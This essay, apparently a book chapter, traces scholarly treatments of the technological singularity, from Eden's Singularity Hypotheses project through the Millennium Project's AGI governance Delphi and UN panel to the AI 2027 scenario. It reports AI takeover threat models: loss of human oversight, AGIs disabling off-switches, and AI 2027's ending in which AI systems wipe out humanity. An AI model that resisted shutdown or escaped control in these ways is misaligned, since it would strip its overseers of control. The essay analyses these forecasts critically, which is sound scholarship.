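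Nobody in 2006 had the authority to decide who could speak as a futurist. In its contributor notes, the magazine identified an inventor, a doctor, a systems theorist, a nanotechnologist, a novelist and a health researcher, but no futurists. The profession later tried to distance itself from singularity advocates, but those efforts are a poor guide to whom to believe. Hall was right about the order of AI and brain scanning despite working outside the profession, and Eckersley's question about what people want required no skill in forecasting.

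## The Singularity Hypotheses project, 2009 to 2016

The 2006 debate took place in a popular magazine, where contributors had little room to define their terms or answer one another. In 2009 the computer scientist Amnon Eden began trying to make the singularity a subject of ordinary scholarship. He had noticed that sceptics dismissed the idea as speculation or even pseudoscience, but that it was unclear which arguments they were attacking.

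### Two conferences and a book

Eden organised a track called "Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies" at the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Barcelona in July 2009 and in Munich in October 2010. "Acceleration Studies" was the name of the speciality Smart was trying to found. Speakers came from Dartmouth College, the Singularity Institute (a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) and elsewhere. They discussed how to estimate the probability of a disaster, and compared a possible arms race in AI with the Cold War. Nobody argued for ignoring the risks of AI, and Eden concluded that a proper debate had yet to take place.

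For the Munich meeting, Eden (2010) asked the speakers what exactly the singularity hypothesis claims, whether evidence could refute or corroborate it, and if so, how. He also asked whether a singularity would be a sudden break or a long process, what evidence suggests that one will happen by 2050, and what, if anything, is accelerating. The question about refutation was the most important, and the project never fully answered it.

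In October 2010 Eden and three philosophers, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, invited almost everyone who had studied the subject to write for a book. They wanted contributors who disagreed, and later asked known critics to write short replies. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012) explained that many commentators doubted the rigour of forecasts about the singularity, so the editors had recruited computer scientists, physicists, philosophers, biologists and economists to assess those forecasts.

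The book has an introduction and 19 essays. Steinhart's contents list, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, shows 21 replies to 17 of them. Some replies are more hostile than others. Kurzweil and Vinge both answered Modis, who had written that the singularity cannot happen, and Yudkowsky answered two other sceptics. But some critics got replies from people who largely agreed with them.

Some of the essays have aged better than others. Itamar Arel conjectured that machines might reach general intelligence by combining deep learning, for perception, with reinforcement learning, for decisions. Developers have since used that combination in many of their most capable systems. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti found none of the philosophical objections to human-like AI compelling, but thought the recent history of AI and neuroscience pointed to a slowdown. Their essay appeared just as neural networks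 were starting to improve quickly.

### Eden's formula

In 2016 Eden set out what he had learned in a report for policymakers. His first conclusion was the formula "Singularity = Acceleration + Discontinuity + Superintelligence". *Acceleration* means that some quantity grows at an increasing rate. *Discontinuity* means a turning point in human history, after which people cannot understand or foresee events as they did before. *Superintelligence* means minds so far beyond ours that IQ tests would be useless for measuring them. The introduction to the 2012 book had left out superintelligence because the editors thought the other terms implied it.

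These components roughly match Yudkowsky's three schools. Yudkowsky thought the schools' bolder claims conflicted, whereas Eden requires all three components at once. Eden wrote that every careful account of a singularity by mid-century includes them. This claim is hard to refute, because he could call any account that lacks one of the components careless.

Eden next concluded that accounts of the singularity describe one of two events. In the AI version, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, which he calls *intelligence amplification*, people become superintelligent by merging with technology, and overcome disease and ageing. He thought that much of the public dispute came from confusing the two. The distinction helps match criticisms to forecasts. Gidley's objections to merging with machines, for example, apply only to the second.

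The distinction is less useful for predicting outcomes. Eden describes the AI version as often dystopian and the human version as usually utopian, but well-behaved machines could cure diseases, and a few enhanced people could oppress everyone else. Kurzweil also expected both events, with machine intelligence helping people enhance themselves, whereas Eden presents the two as competitors in a race. So far, machines have improved far more than human brains, and some later writers have dropped the human version. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, for example, attributes the break in history to AI alone.

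Eden also concluded that "pulp" singularities, such as the robot uprising in the *Terminator* films, are not scientific hypotheses. He complained that critics attack film plots and then claim to have refuted scholars. Serious writers worry about machines that are indifferent to people rather than hostile. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without meaning to, and a superintelligence with some unrelated goal might do the same to humans.

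This is a fair complaint about critics, but Eden confuses an implausible claim with an unscientific one. "Hostile robots will attack cities before 2045" is implausible, but anyone could check it on 1 January 2045, and more easily than the claim that history will pass through a discontinuity. If the scholarly versions are hypotheses and the films are not, it must be because scholars give arguments and evidence.

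### What would count against it

Acceleration is the easiest component to test, provided the forecaster says what is accelerating. For example, someone might predict that the world economy will double in under five years at some point before 2050. That would require growth of about 15 per cent a year, whereas growth of 3 per cent doubles an economy about every 23 years. If growth stays near 3 per cent until 2050, the prediction is wrong. But Eden accepts many quantities, including intelligence, computations per dollar, economic output, the flow of energy and the timing of historical milestones. At least one of them will be speeding up at almost any time, so a defender who can choose the quantity afterwards can almost always claim to have been right.

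Superintelligence needs a measure too, and Eden admits there isn't a good one. IQ tests are designed for people. He considers a more general measure by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent, whether human, animal or machine, by how well it achieves goals across many environments. The measure relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, and no program can calculate this in every case. A forecaster can avoid this problem by agreeing on a list of tasks beforehand. If no machine outperforms the best people at nearly all of them by the stated date, the forecast has failed.

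An agreed list would also make it harder for sceptics to redefine intelligence after every success and so deny forever that machines are becoming intelligent. Eden observes that experts in the 1970s regarded chess and the quiz game *Jeopardy!* as serious challenges for AI, but people stopped treating them as signs of intelligence after computers won at both.

Discontinuity is much harder to test because it can mean at least two things. One is a turning point in history, which in Eden's account may last a few hours or several decades. A break that lasts decades looks much like rapid continuous change. Historians call the Industrial Revolution a turning point, although it happened gradually for the people living through it. Evidence could count against a forecast of this kind of turning point only if the forecaster said in advance how much would change and how quickly.

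The other meaning, Vinge's, is that people can't foresee what comes after the singularity. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters to predict the ten years after some agreed milestone in AI. If these predictions were about as accurate as predictions for other decades, the milestone would not have made the future harder to foresee. If they were much less accurate, that would be evidence that it had, though forecasters also do badly after wars and financial crises.

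In *The Singularity Isn’t Simple! (However We Look at It)*, the computer scientist Grout (2018) suspects that writers on the subject confuse uncertainty with discontinuity. He points out that if the singularity happened one night, most of us would probably still wake up the next morning. He also distinguishes three ways to define the event: by the technologies that must combine to cause it, by a test that shows it has occurred, or by developments that seem to lead towards it. Eden's formula describes a result but doesn't include a test for whether it has occurred.

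The formula therefore makes the idea tidier but not testable. It helps critics say which part they reject, and forecasters can use it as a checklist because they still have to add a quantity, a threshold and a date. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad adopts the 2012 version but requires a singularity hypothesis to specify its quantity first, so that its defenders can't choose one later.

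### Chaisson's many singularities

Eden saw a powerful argument against singularity hypotheses in the work of the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who measures complexity by the flow of energy. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, Chaisson (2012) accepts that change is accelerating and that a technological singularity is near, but denies that it would be unique. In his view, life, multicellular organisms and language were each as much of a break with what came before as a technological singularity would be.

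Chaisson's measure, *energy rate density*, is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 2 for a human body and 15 for a human brain. For human society, he divides the energy that people use by their combined mass and gets about 50. The Sun's value is so low because its power is small relative to its enormous mass.

The historical figures show a strong acceleration. Chaisson estimates 3 watts per kilogram for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago, 10 for farmers 10,000 years ago, 50 for industrial societies about 200 years ago, and 200 for the most developed countries today. The first increase was roughly threefold and took 290,000 years. The second was fivefold and took just under 10,000 years, and the third was fourfold and took about 200 years.

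Chaisson calls this growth exponential, but each increase took far less time than the one before. Like Modis's list of milestones, his figures follow a curve that rises toward infinity as it approaches the present. The last figure exaggerates the acceleration because it covers only the richest countries. Chaisson's average for the whole world today, 50, is no higher than his figure for early industrial societies.

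Chaisson's objection to uniqueness weakens Eden's formula less than Eden thought. The formula requires a turning point in human history, and an event can be ordinary on a cosmic scale but decisive for those who live through it. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs caused only one of several mass extinctions, but it was still decisive for the dinosaurs. Chaisson does give a reason to expect a less violent outcome, since many earlier steps led to coexistence. For example, plants did not disappear when animals evolved. But he also writes that his data can't show whether machines will coexist with people, merge with them or replace them.

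More seriously, the measure misses the kind of progress that singularity writers care about. Chaisson calculates about 32 watts per kilogram for the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, and 28 for a laptop of about 2012. He says the laptop nearly matched the early supercomputers in speed and capability while using only 60 watts. By his measure, then, computers became slightly less complex over decades when computation became vastly cheaper. Chaisson warns that he is measuring complexity and not necessarily intelligence. Eden's summary omits that warning, although the distinction means the data can't show whether a jump in intelligence would be a break.

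Modis, who wrote the printed reply, praised the measure as the best attempt he had seen to quantify complexity, but doubted some of its results. He wrote that nobody would accept that cycling is ten times as complex as playing the violin. Chaisson's own figures make it only four times as complex, which is still hard to believe. Modis also thought Chaisson should have extended his curves into the future, where Modis expected them to level off.

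In his own chapter, Modis argued that society restrains runaway trends, and gave road deaths, AIDS and overpopulation as examples. Population growth did slow without any central plan, as von Foerster's failed curve shows. But road deaths and AIDS are harms that people wanted to reduce, whereas companies and governments are competing to make AI more capable. Modis also cited signs of a slowdown, including a claim that the number of Internet users had stopped growing for the time being, but that number has since more than doubled.

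### Faith and evidence

Two chapters in the book compare belief in the singularity with religion. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot writes that Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler hope that people will live on as software. She argues that this closely resembles the hope of resurrection, with a superintelligence in the place of God.

Proudfoot's main argument is about personal identity. Suppose engineers scan Ann's brain and, after her death, run two copies of her mind on separate computers. If each copy is Ann, then by ordinary logic they are the same person, but they can have different experiences and disagree. It would also be odd to say that the first copy was Ann until someone switched on the second. Proudfoot considers several ways out, including *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true, and finds problems with each.

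In his reply, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen agreed about the resemblance to religion but called the argument about identity "analytic nitpicking". He thought personal identity is naturally vague and rests on continuity. He considered himself the same person as forty years earlier because he had changed gradually, not because some fixed pattern had survived. On this view Ann's copies are not Ann, because they begin long after her death without her body or surroundings. But someone who replaced parts of her body with electronics one at a time might survive. Heylighen's position is more convincing for everyday life, though it doesn't solve Proudfoot's puzzle, since gradual replacement could also end with two people if someone reassembled the discarded parts.

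The argument applies only to the human version of the singularity, since a machine can design better machines whether or not Ann survives as software. Proudfoot also suggests that fear of death may explain the appeal of these hopes, but acknowledges that this would not disprove the singularity hypothesis. However, if people believe in digital immortality because they are afraid to die, the number of believers is only weak evidence that it is possible.

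Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello make the broader charge that believers in the singularity are *fideists*, people who believe on faith alone. They compare the singularity to the miracles of Christianity because both are weighty, unseen and far off in time. They argue that a strict rationalist would accept such an event only with a proof from premises that are certain, and a strict empiricist only with observations, and that believers in the singularity have neither. They add that this does not show that the singularity won't happen.

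They mainly attack the premise that machines will eventually reach human-level intelligence. They point out that human minds might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. If so, and if AI has to run on ordinary computers, machines could never equal people. Since this possibility is consistent, the premise isn't certain, and any argument that relies on it can be no more certain than the premise itself.

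The argument sets the standard far too high. By the same reasoning, someone who expects trains to exist in 2050 is a fideist, because she can neither prove it nor observe it. Flechtheim's idea of credibility covers the many beliefs between proof and faith, which people hold more or less strongly according to the evidence. In *Charlie Stross*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, readers objected that people who offer arguments, even bad ones, are not fideists.

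Michael Anissimov, an advocate of the singularity, wrote one of the two printed replies. He asked what evidence there was that brains do anything an ordinary computer can't, and suspected that the three had started from a feeling that humans are special. Vinge wrote the other reply and conceded more. He thought that strict proof was of little use outside mathematics, and that planners should consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks, which is close to what a foresight consultant would recommend. He also thought that some entrepreneurs need a little faith, because without it the world would have fewer failures but would lose or delay many innovations.

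Bringsjord's group also proposed a milestone, a machine that could write a program from a description of a simple function in ordinary mathematical notation. Vinge thought computers of 2012 could probably do this. Today's language models do it routinely, so people could check at least one of the book's disagreements.

Scholars of religion have continued the comparison. Geraci and Robinson describe how claims by Moravec and Kurzweil take their structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler studies communities that want to perfect human rationality and look down on religion, yet return to religious stories and themes. These scholars treat the singularity as an image of the future, much as Polak might have, and do not need to settle whether it will happen.

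### The scholars who took it up

Marcus Hutter, whose measure of intelligence Eden had discussed, wrote in March 2013 that the singularity had finally become an acceptable subject for research. The publisher used his comment to promote Eden and colleagues' book, so it is hardly neutral evidence, but philosophers and AI researchers did go on to study the idea. Few of them had any connection with futures studies. *Singularity Hypotheses* includes an essay by Modis, a business forecaster, and a reply by a Peter Bishop, who may be the futurist of that name from the University of Houston. MIRI was much better represented, with at least three essays by its researchers. One of these, by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), reviews the evidence that human-level AI will arrive this century and that an intelligence explosion will follow.

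Later work has made more specific claims. According to *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper for the effective altruism community, he considers the case for the singularity hypothesis surprisingly thin. The version he attacks predicts that AI systems will improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they surpass people by orders of magnitude, and that a discontinuity in history will follow. He argues that the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom failed to justify the growth this requires.

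*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to the sceptics by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, is half philosophical and half empirical. It defines the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. This definition drops the requirement for a break in history, which is the hardest component to test. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, treating the most extreme accelerations as highly improbable but arguing that AI systems could improve themselves enough in a short time to matter for safety. Each of these papers makes a fairly definite claim that readers can dispute, which was seldom possible in 2009.

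Other disciplines have joined the debate. A special issue of the journal *Information* became *AI and the Singularity* (2020), a collection edited by Adriana Braga and Robert Logan. But the most sustained argument has been among philosophers and the organisations that study AI risk.

A survey written for LessWrong readers helps explain why these researchers made so little use of futures studies. Its author was doing contract work on forecasting for MIRI and wanted to learn what the older field had to offer. He listed its main journals, including *Futures*, *foresight* and the *Journal of Futures Studies*, and noted that Inayatullah's name came up repeatedly in his searches. He judged *Futures* the most serious, with an impact factor of about 1.1, meaning other articles cited each of its recent papers about once a year on average.

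The author saw no reason to defer to futures studies over other people who had thought about the same questions. He wrote that forecasters can be judged by their accuracy, but futures studies seldom produces clear predictions, so almost anyone can claim to be a futurologist. He had more confidence in scenario planning, which he thought was closer to reality because businesses and governments use it, though he described some of these views as crude impressions. He also noticed that futures scholars rarely cited Kurzweil, and that forecasters and futurists had little to do with each other.

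His criticism relies mainly on the test of checkable claims, one of several tests of rigour that futurists dispute. The test is reasonable for someone who wants to know when superintelligence will arrive, but it is a poor way to judge Dator's workshops or Slaughter's critiques, which were never meant to produce dates. Much of the literature on the singularity would also fail it, since the writers had not agreed on what would refute their claims. The professional futurists who joked about the "Singaporularity" had been just as quick to dismiss the other side. Each group could have learned from the other, because the futurists had long experience of comparing different futures and the AI researchers knew much more about the machines.

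### Is there a field of singularity studies?

Some people now describe "singularity studies" as an interdisciplinary academic field. The name is promoted by the Japan Society of Singularity Studies, which released the preface to a textbook in 2024. Supporters also point to programmes at Oxford, Stanford and Keio University in Japan. The Oxford programme is probably Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, but its researchers also studied many other large risks, and it closed in 2024.

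Supporters of singularity studies list its subjects as the ethics of AI, the social effects of technology, communication and coexistence between people and AI, and the redesign of social systems. Researchers could study all of these even if no singularity ever happened, and many already do in departments of philosophy, law and computer science. Supporters also want to help design a desirable future, which futurists who work on preferable futures have been trying to do for decades. Little belongs to singularity studies alone except the question of whether and how a singularity might occur.

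Supporters admit that the field has yet to organise its theories, methods and teaching. It has a society and the beginnings of a textbook, but the history of futures studies shows that institutions don't create agreement about what counts as bad work. The philosophers who argue over Thorstad's paper come closer to such agreement, although they don't use the field's name. They work from similar definitions, identify the premises they reject and reply to one another's objections. They brought those habits from philosophy, so their success is better evidence that existing disciplines can study the singularity than that it needs its own.

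## The Millennium Project's study of artificial general intelligence

The philosophers and AI researchers who took up the singularity after 2012 worked mostly without futurists. In 2023 the Millennium Project, an established futures organisation, began its own study of the subject, using interviews, a Delphi survey and scenarios. It wrote of a "transition" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and rarely mentioned a singularity.

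The Millennium Project is a non-profit think tank in Washington, founded in 1996. According to The Millennium Project (2026), more than 4,500 experts have taken part in its research, and it has over 70 Nodes, groups of people and institutions around the world that help with its studies. Its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, led the AGI study. Theodore Gordon, another member, asked experts in 1964 about computers becoming the most significant form of intelligence, and almost sixty years later he answered a questionnaire on much the same subject.

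### How a real-time Delphi works

A real-time Delphi replaces the usual rounds with a single questionnaire that stays online until a deadline. Participants can return as often as they like to read others' responses and edit their own. The Millennium Project told participants in its AGI study that they could skip questions and that no name would appear beside an answer unless the participant added it.

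Suppose the organisers ask participants to rate, from 1 to 10, how important it is that inspectors can visit an AGI laboratory without warning. Ana, a trade lawyer, logs in during the first week, when four people have given ratings of 4, 8, 9 and 9 without explaining them. She gives a 5 because she expects companies to worry about their trade secrets. Two weeks later there are thirty answers, with a median of 8. A former chemical weapons inspector has described how inspectors can check a factory without learning its formulas, and Ana raises her rating to 7. On her last visit she reads an engineer's comment that an inspector could examine a trained neural network for a week and learn nothing. She keeps her 7 but adds that inspectors would need their own technical staff.

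When the survey closes, the organisers count only Ana's final rating of 7. That rating is the same whether she changed her mind because the inspector had a good argument or because most people had given higher numbers. A participant who logged in once during the first week counts as much as she does, although he saw almost none of the arguments.

### Phase 1: what the experts expected

The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) defines AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously to solve new problems as well as or better than people. It defines artificial superintelligence as AGI that has become independent of humans and pursues its own goals "without human understanding, awareness, or control". The Future of Life Institute, which had organised a public call to pause large AI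 experiments, helped fund this phase of the study.

The project sought answers to 22 questions from 55 experts and thought leaders, either by asking them directly or by drawing on their public remarks. In its 2026 press release, it says it interviewed 55 leading thinkers, but in slides from November 2023, the Millennium Project (2023) reported interviewing about 25 and "documenting" another 30. The difference matters because an interviewee can ask what a question means, while an editor has to guess which public remarks would answer it.

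Some questions were about values, enforcement and organised crime, and one was about whether AGIs should have rights. None was about how likely AGI was or when it would arrive. In answering the first, about the trajectory "to much more capable AGI", several experts volunteered dates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was possible in a few years, or maybe within a decade. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected it in perhaps twenty years or less and did not rule out five. Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, thought the missing ideas would take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at the necessary scale.

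Two respondents repeated older ideas about the singularity without using the word. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI network SingularityNET, expected a roughly human-level system to rewrite and improve itself until it became superintelligent, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Hinton compared the future to fog, in which you can see clearly for a hundred yards and not at all at two hundred, and put the wall about five years away. Vinge's "opaque wall" stood at a particular event that people would one day reach, whereas Hinton's moves with the observer, which is a reason to be modest about any forecast beyond five years, whether or not superintelligence is coming.

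### Phase 2: what the panel rated

The second phase was a real-time Delphi on how to govern AGI, open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question. The project's later summary, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, states that 335 people "assessed" the proposals, which is close to the number who signed in but about a hundred more than the number who answered.

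Participants rated 41 possible requirements, and the organisers ranked these by the share of people who gave a 9 or a 10. The top requirement, at 75 per cent, was that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention. Nearly as many people gave a 9 or a 10 to the requirements that an AGI must always identify itself as AI (74 per cent) and must not let unauthorised people or machines change it (73 per cent). Only 28 per cent rated learning from the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that highly. Sixty per cent did so for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, although one participant pointed out that Asimov used the laws as a plot device and often showed them failing.

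The ranking treats an 8 the same as a 1, so low percentages suggest more opposition than there was. One participant called two of the proposals sound but gave them 8s, doubting that the UN could carry them out. A participant also admitted giving a 10 to monitoring for early signs of superintelligence partly because a high score would encourage discussion.

The requirement closest to the intelligence explosion was "recursive self-improvement and self-replication with human supervision", which 41 per cent gave the top rating. A person might have rated it low because they wanted to forbid self-improvement altogether or because they thought supervision unnecessary, and the percentage doesn't show which.

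The panel also rated five models of global governance for effectiveness. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with existing agencies | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% |
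| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% |

Barely half the participants, 90 of 179, supported the winning model. Almost as many supported decentralised AGI as supported a UN agency, though these are close to opposites. Several comments on the decentralised model said it would probably happen anyway, so some participants may have rated how likely it was instead of how well it would work.

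### What a Delphi can and can't show

Andersson criticises Delphi for treating convergence as accuracy. For example, if five experts expect AGI in 2028, 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2070, the median is 2035 and the range is 42 years. If each expert sees the median and moves halfway towards it, the range shrinks to 21 years but the median stays at 2035. The group now looks twice as sure, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

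The governance ratings don't show much false agreement of this kind, since opinions on all five models still varied widely. But the project published only the final ratings, so readers can't tell how many people revised their answers or in which direction.

Selection is a bigger problem for this study. The Nodes and the project's other contacts recruited the panel, which was 76 per cent male among those who gave their gender and less than 3 per cent African. The list of participants has five people from one Basque company, LKS, and only four based in Africa. It also includes Glenn himself and two people from Singularity University. People who volunteer for a survey on governing AGI also tend to think that AGI is coming and should be governed. A different panel could easily have reversed the order of the five models, which are only nine percentage points apart.

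A defender of the method can reply that its purpose is to gather reasons and options, and that the percentages are incidental. The comments support this. Seventy per cent of participants gave the highest rating to an off-switch that people or software could use when an AGI broke its rules, but a few warned that switching off a system a hospital depended on could kill patients, and that an attacker could use the switch as a weapon. One suggested switching off separate modules instead. These comments are more useful to someone designing a regulation than the percentage is.

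In response to the open question about governance, panellists proposed models based on aviation, medicines and technical standards. Under the medicines model, developers would have to test their products and report the effects, and a regulator could later withdraw a licence. An unrepresentative panel is less of a problem for these proposals than for the ratings, because a proposal can be good even if only one panellist supports it. Such a panel can still miss options that people outside it might have suggested.

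### Phase 3: five scenarios for 2035

In August 2026 the project published the whole study, with five scenarios of how AGI governance might develop by 2035, ranging from failure to success. The scenarios are by Glenn, Goertzel, the futurists David Wood and José Cordeiro, and Mariana Todorova, who represents Bulgaria on AI at UNESCO.

Five authors should bring a wider range of views than one would, but some of them had also taken part in the earlier phases. Goertzel was among the 55 experts, and the organisers had named his SingularityNET as an example in the question on decentralised AGI. Cordeiro and Glenn took part in the Delphi. The scenarios also drew on the Phase 1 and Phase 2 results, so a view missing from those phases was less likely to appear in the third.

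### The report for the former presidents

Glenn's work reached the United Nations through the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents that can advise but cannot commit the UN to anything. In April 2025 the Council still hoped for permanent observer status at the Assembly, according to a declaration that the Slovak diplomat Galbavy (2025) forwarded in a *Letter dated 22 April 2025*.

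At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, the Council called for a panel of AGI experts. Glenn chaired it, and its eight other members included Russell, Todorova and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on David Wood's blog, quotes the panel's instructions. The instructions were to "stress the urgency" of the subject, and they already included the claim that many experts thought AGI possible within one to five years. The panel's conclusion that action was urgent is therefore weaker evidence than if its members had been free to conclude the opposite.

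The panel published its report in May 2025. It listed six outcomes that governments should try to prevent:

- irreversible loss of human oversight
- new weapons of mass destruction
- attacks on critical infrastructure
- extreme concentration of power
- threats to human existence
- the loss of AGI's extraordinary benefits

It recommended a special session of the General Assembly to consider an observatory to track progress and give early warnings, a system for certifying safe AGI, a framework convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency. Under the heading on certification, the published text repeats an earlier paragraph about the need for governance and never describes how certification would work.

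All the panel members agreed that AGI "might well be developed within this decade". Two years earlier, Russell had said it would take at least one decade and perhaps two. He may have changed his mind as the systems improved, but "might well" is also vague enough that someone who put the chance at 15 per cent and someone who put it at 80 per cent could both sign the statement, and the absence of AGI in 2031 would not prove either of them wrong.

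If a treaty takes years and the possible harm is enormous, governments should start work even if estimates of when AGI will arrive are vague and the chance of it arriving this decade is fairly low. Choosing between the four measures requires a more precise estimate, because they would take different amounts of time to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and the panel thought AGI would be far more complicated to govern than nuclear energy. If AGI is two years away, the observatory is the only proposal likely to be ready in time.

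### What followed

In *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn (2025) told his colleagues that the Council had discussed the report at a dinner for the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock. The Assembly had meanwhile created a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio. Fair Observer's opinion article *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026) argued that this panel neglected AGI and that the UN should use Glenn's panel instead.

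Bengio shared part of the complaint. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, slides for the Council in May, Glenn (2026) quotes him as saying that the new panel had no working group on AGI. Its members worried more about present harms, inequality and the environment, and industry-affiliated members and ordinary academics resisted "what is more hypothetical". A year after the report, the slides still listed a special session, a draft treaty and the agency study as matters for discussion.

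The scientific panel reported in July. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists the seven areas the report covered, including the trajectory of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety. None is devoted to AGI. However, Boston 25 News' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* says the UN report warns of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

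In September the Security Council scheduled a briefing by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. A European diplomat said its main aim was to draw attention to the risk of AI losing control in ways that threaten international security, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip*. The day before, President Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which makes a UN agency with real powers unlikely while he is in office. It is unclear how much Glenn's panel contributed to the debate, because the Security Council first discussed the risks of AI in 2023, before the panel existed.

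### Transition or singularity

The Phase 2 report uses "singularity" to describe an event only once. Boris Grozdanoff, a participant from Sofia, put the chance of "a singularity event within the next 6 years", which means by the end of 2029, at 90 per cent. He expected AI to develop goals that people could neither understand nor influence, and thought humanity would most probably blend with it. This is the most definite forecast in the report, but the organisers did not ask anyone else to rate it.

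Most of the idea survives under other names. Like Vinge, the project describes superintelligence as beyond human understanding. *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), the Dutch version of the UNCPGA panel's report, cites a paper on a "software intelligence explosion" in a footnote to a passage on using AI to speed up AI research. What people are supposed to work on has changed. The project accepts that they may be unable to control superintelligence directly, so it concentrates on the AGI that would come first. Vinge wrote in 1993 that humans were free to set the initial conditions, and Glenn similarly speaks of getting "the initial conditions of AGI right".

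This is a reasonable division of labour for foresight, but it leaves the timing to others. In April 2024 the project reported that many experts thought AGI possible in three to five years, or by 2029 at the latest. Glenn's slides of May 2026 divide AGI into three stages. He notes that some people think the first has already arrived. The second, in which a system rewrites its own code and improves itself, is closer to the project's original definition. He puts it two to five years away, so by 2031. The latest date is now two years later than it was in 2024, which doesn't make the forecast wrong but does matter to anyone relying on it.

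The project also seldom addresses whether people want AGI. None of the five models the panel rated was a ban or a long pause. Participants could propose one only in the open question, which was also the only place to ask, as Eckersley did in response to Kurzweil, why anyone should pursue this future.

The latest study also assumes that AGI will arrive. In *Deadline extended*, Di Berardo (2026) invites experts to join a real-time Delphi, open until 31 December 2026, on how to make AGI more likely to enhance social coherence than to inhibit it by 2035. A participant who doubts that AGI will exist by then has no natural way to answer. The organisers could fix this by first asking everyone to estimate the probability of AGI by 2035, the kind of estimate that forecasting groups such as the one behind *AI 2027* publish. They could then check whether people who expect AGI soon recommend different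 policies from people who don't.

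## AI 2027 and AI forecasting since 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a story that dates Good's intelligence explosion and describes it month by month. Its authors came from AI companies, forecasting contests and policy groups rather than from futures studies. They have since moved their forecasts later and then earlier again, and in November 2026 they concluded that the explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all.

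### How the story was written

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, made a similar forecast in a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo had got nearly everything right before ChatGPT existed. Alexander listed three mistakes: Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022; AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted; and the wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he helped write *AI 2027*, but anyone can check the 2021 post against events.

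OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-author Eli Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wrote it because plenty of people said AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like from beginning to end.

According to the scenario's website, the authors wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then threw that version away and started over. In the published story, AI agents improve gradually during 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and they pass human ability around the middle of the year. They reach superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the Chinese and American governments race each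 other.

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the AI race continues and AI systems wipe out humanity by about 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and builds systems it can control. The authors wrote the disastrous ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems and decide what each would do next. EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*, a wiki page, mentions participants from universities, technology and public policy. The exercises resemble the war-gaming from which Herman Kahn developed scenarios at RAND. An exercise can show that a president would probably learn of a breakthrough late, or that a company would hesitate to tell anyone about it, but not how fast AI will improve, because the organisers have to decide that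 before play begins.

RAND ran exercises on AGI in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had left.

### One story or several

Scenario planners normally compare several futures, and Dator insisted on four. *AI 2027* has one history that splits in two near the end. Both branches contain an intelligence explosion in 2027, so a government that used only this scenario would get no help preparing for AI that stalls or improves steadily for thirty years.

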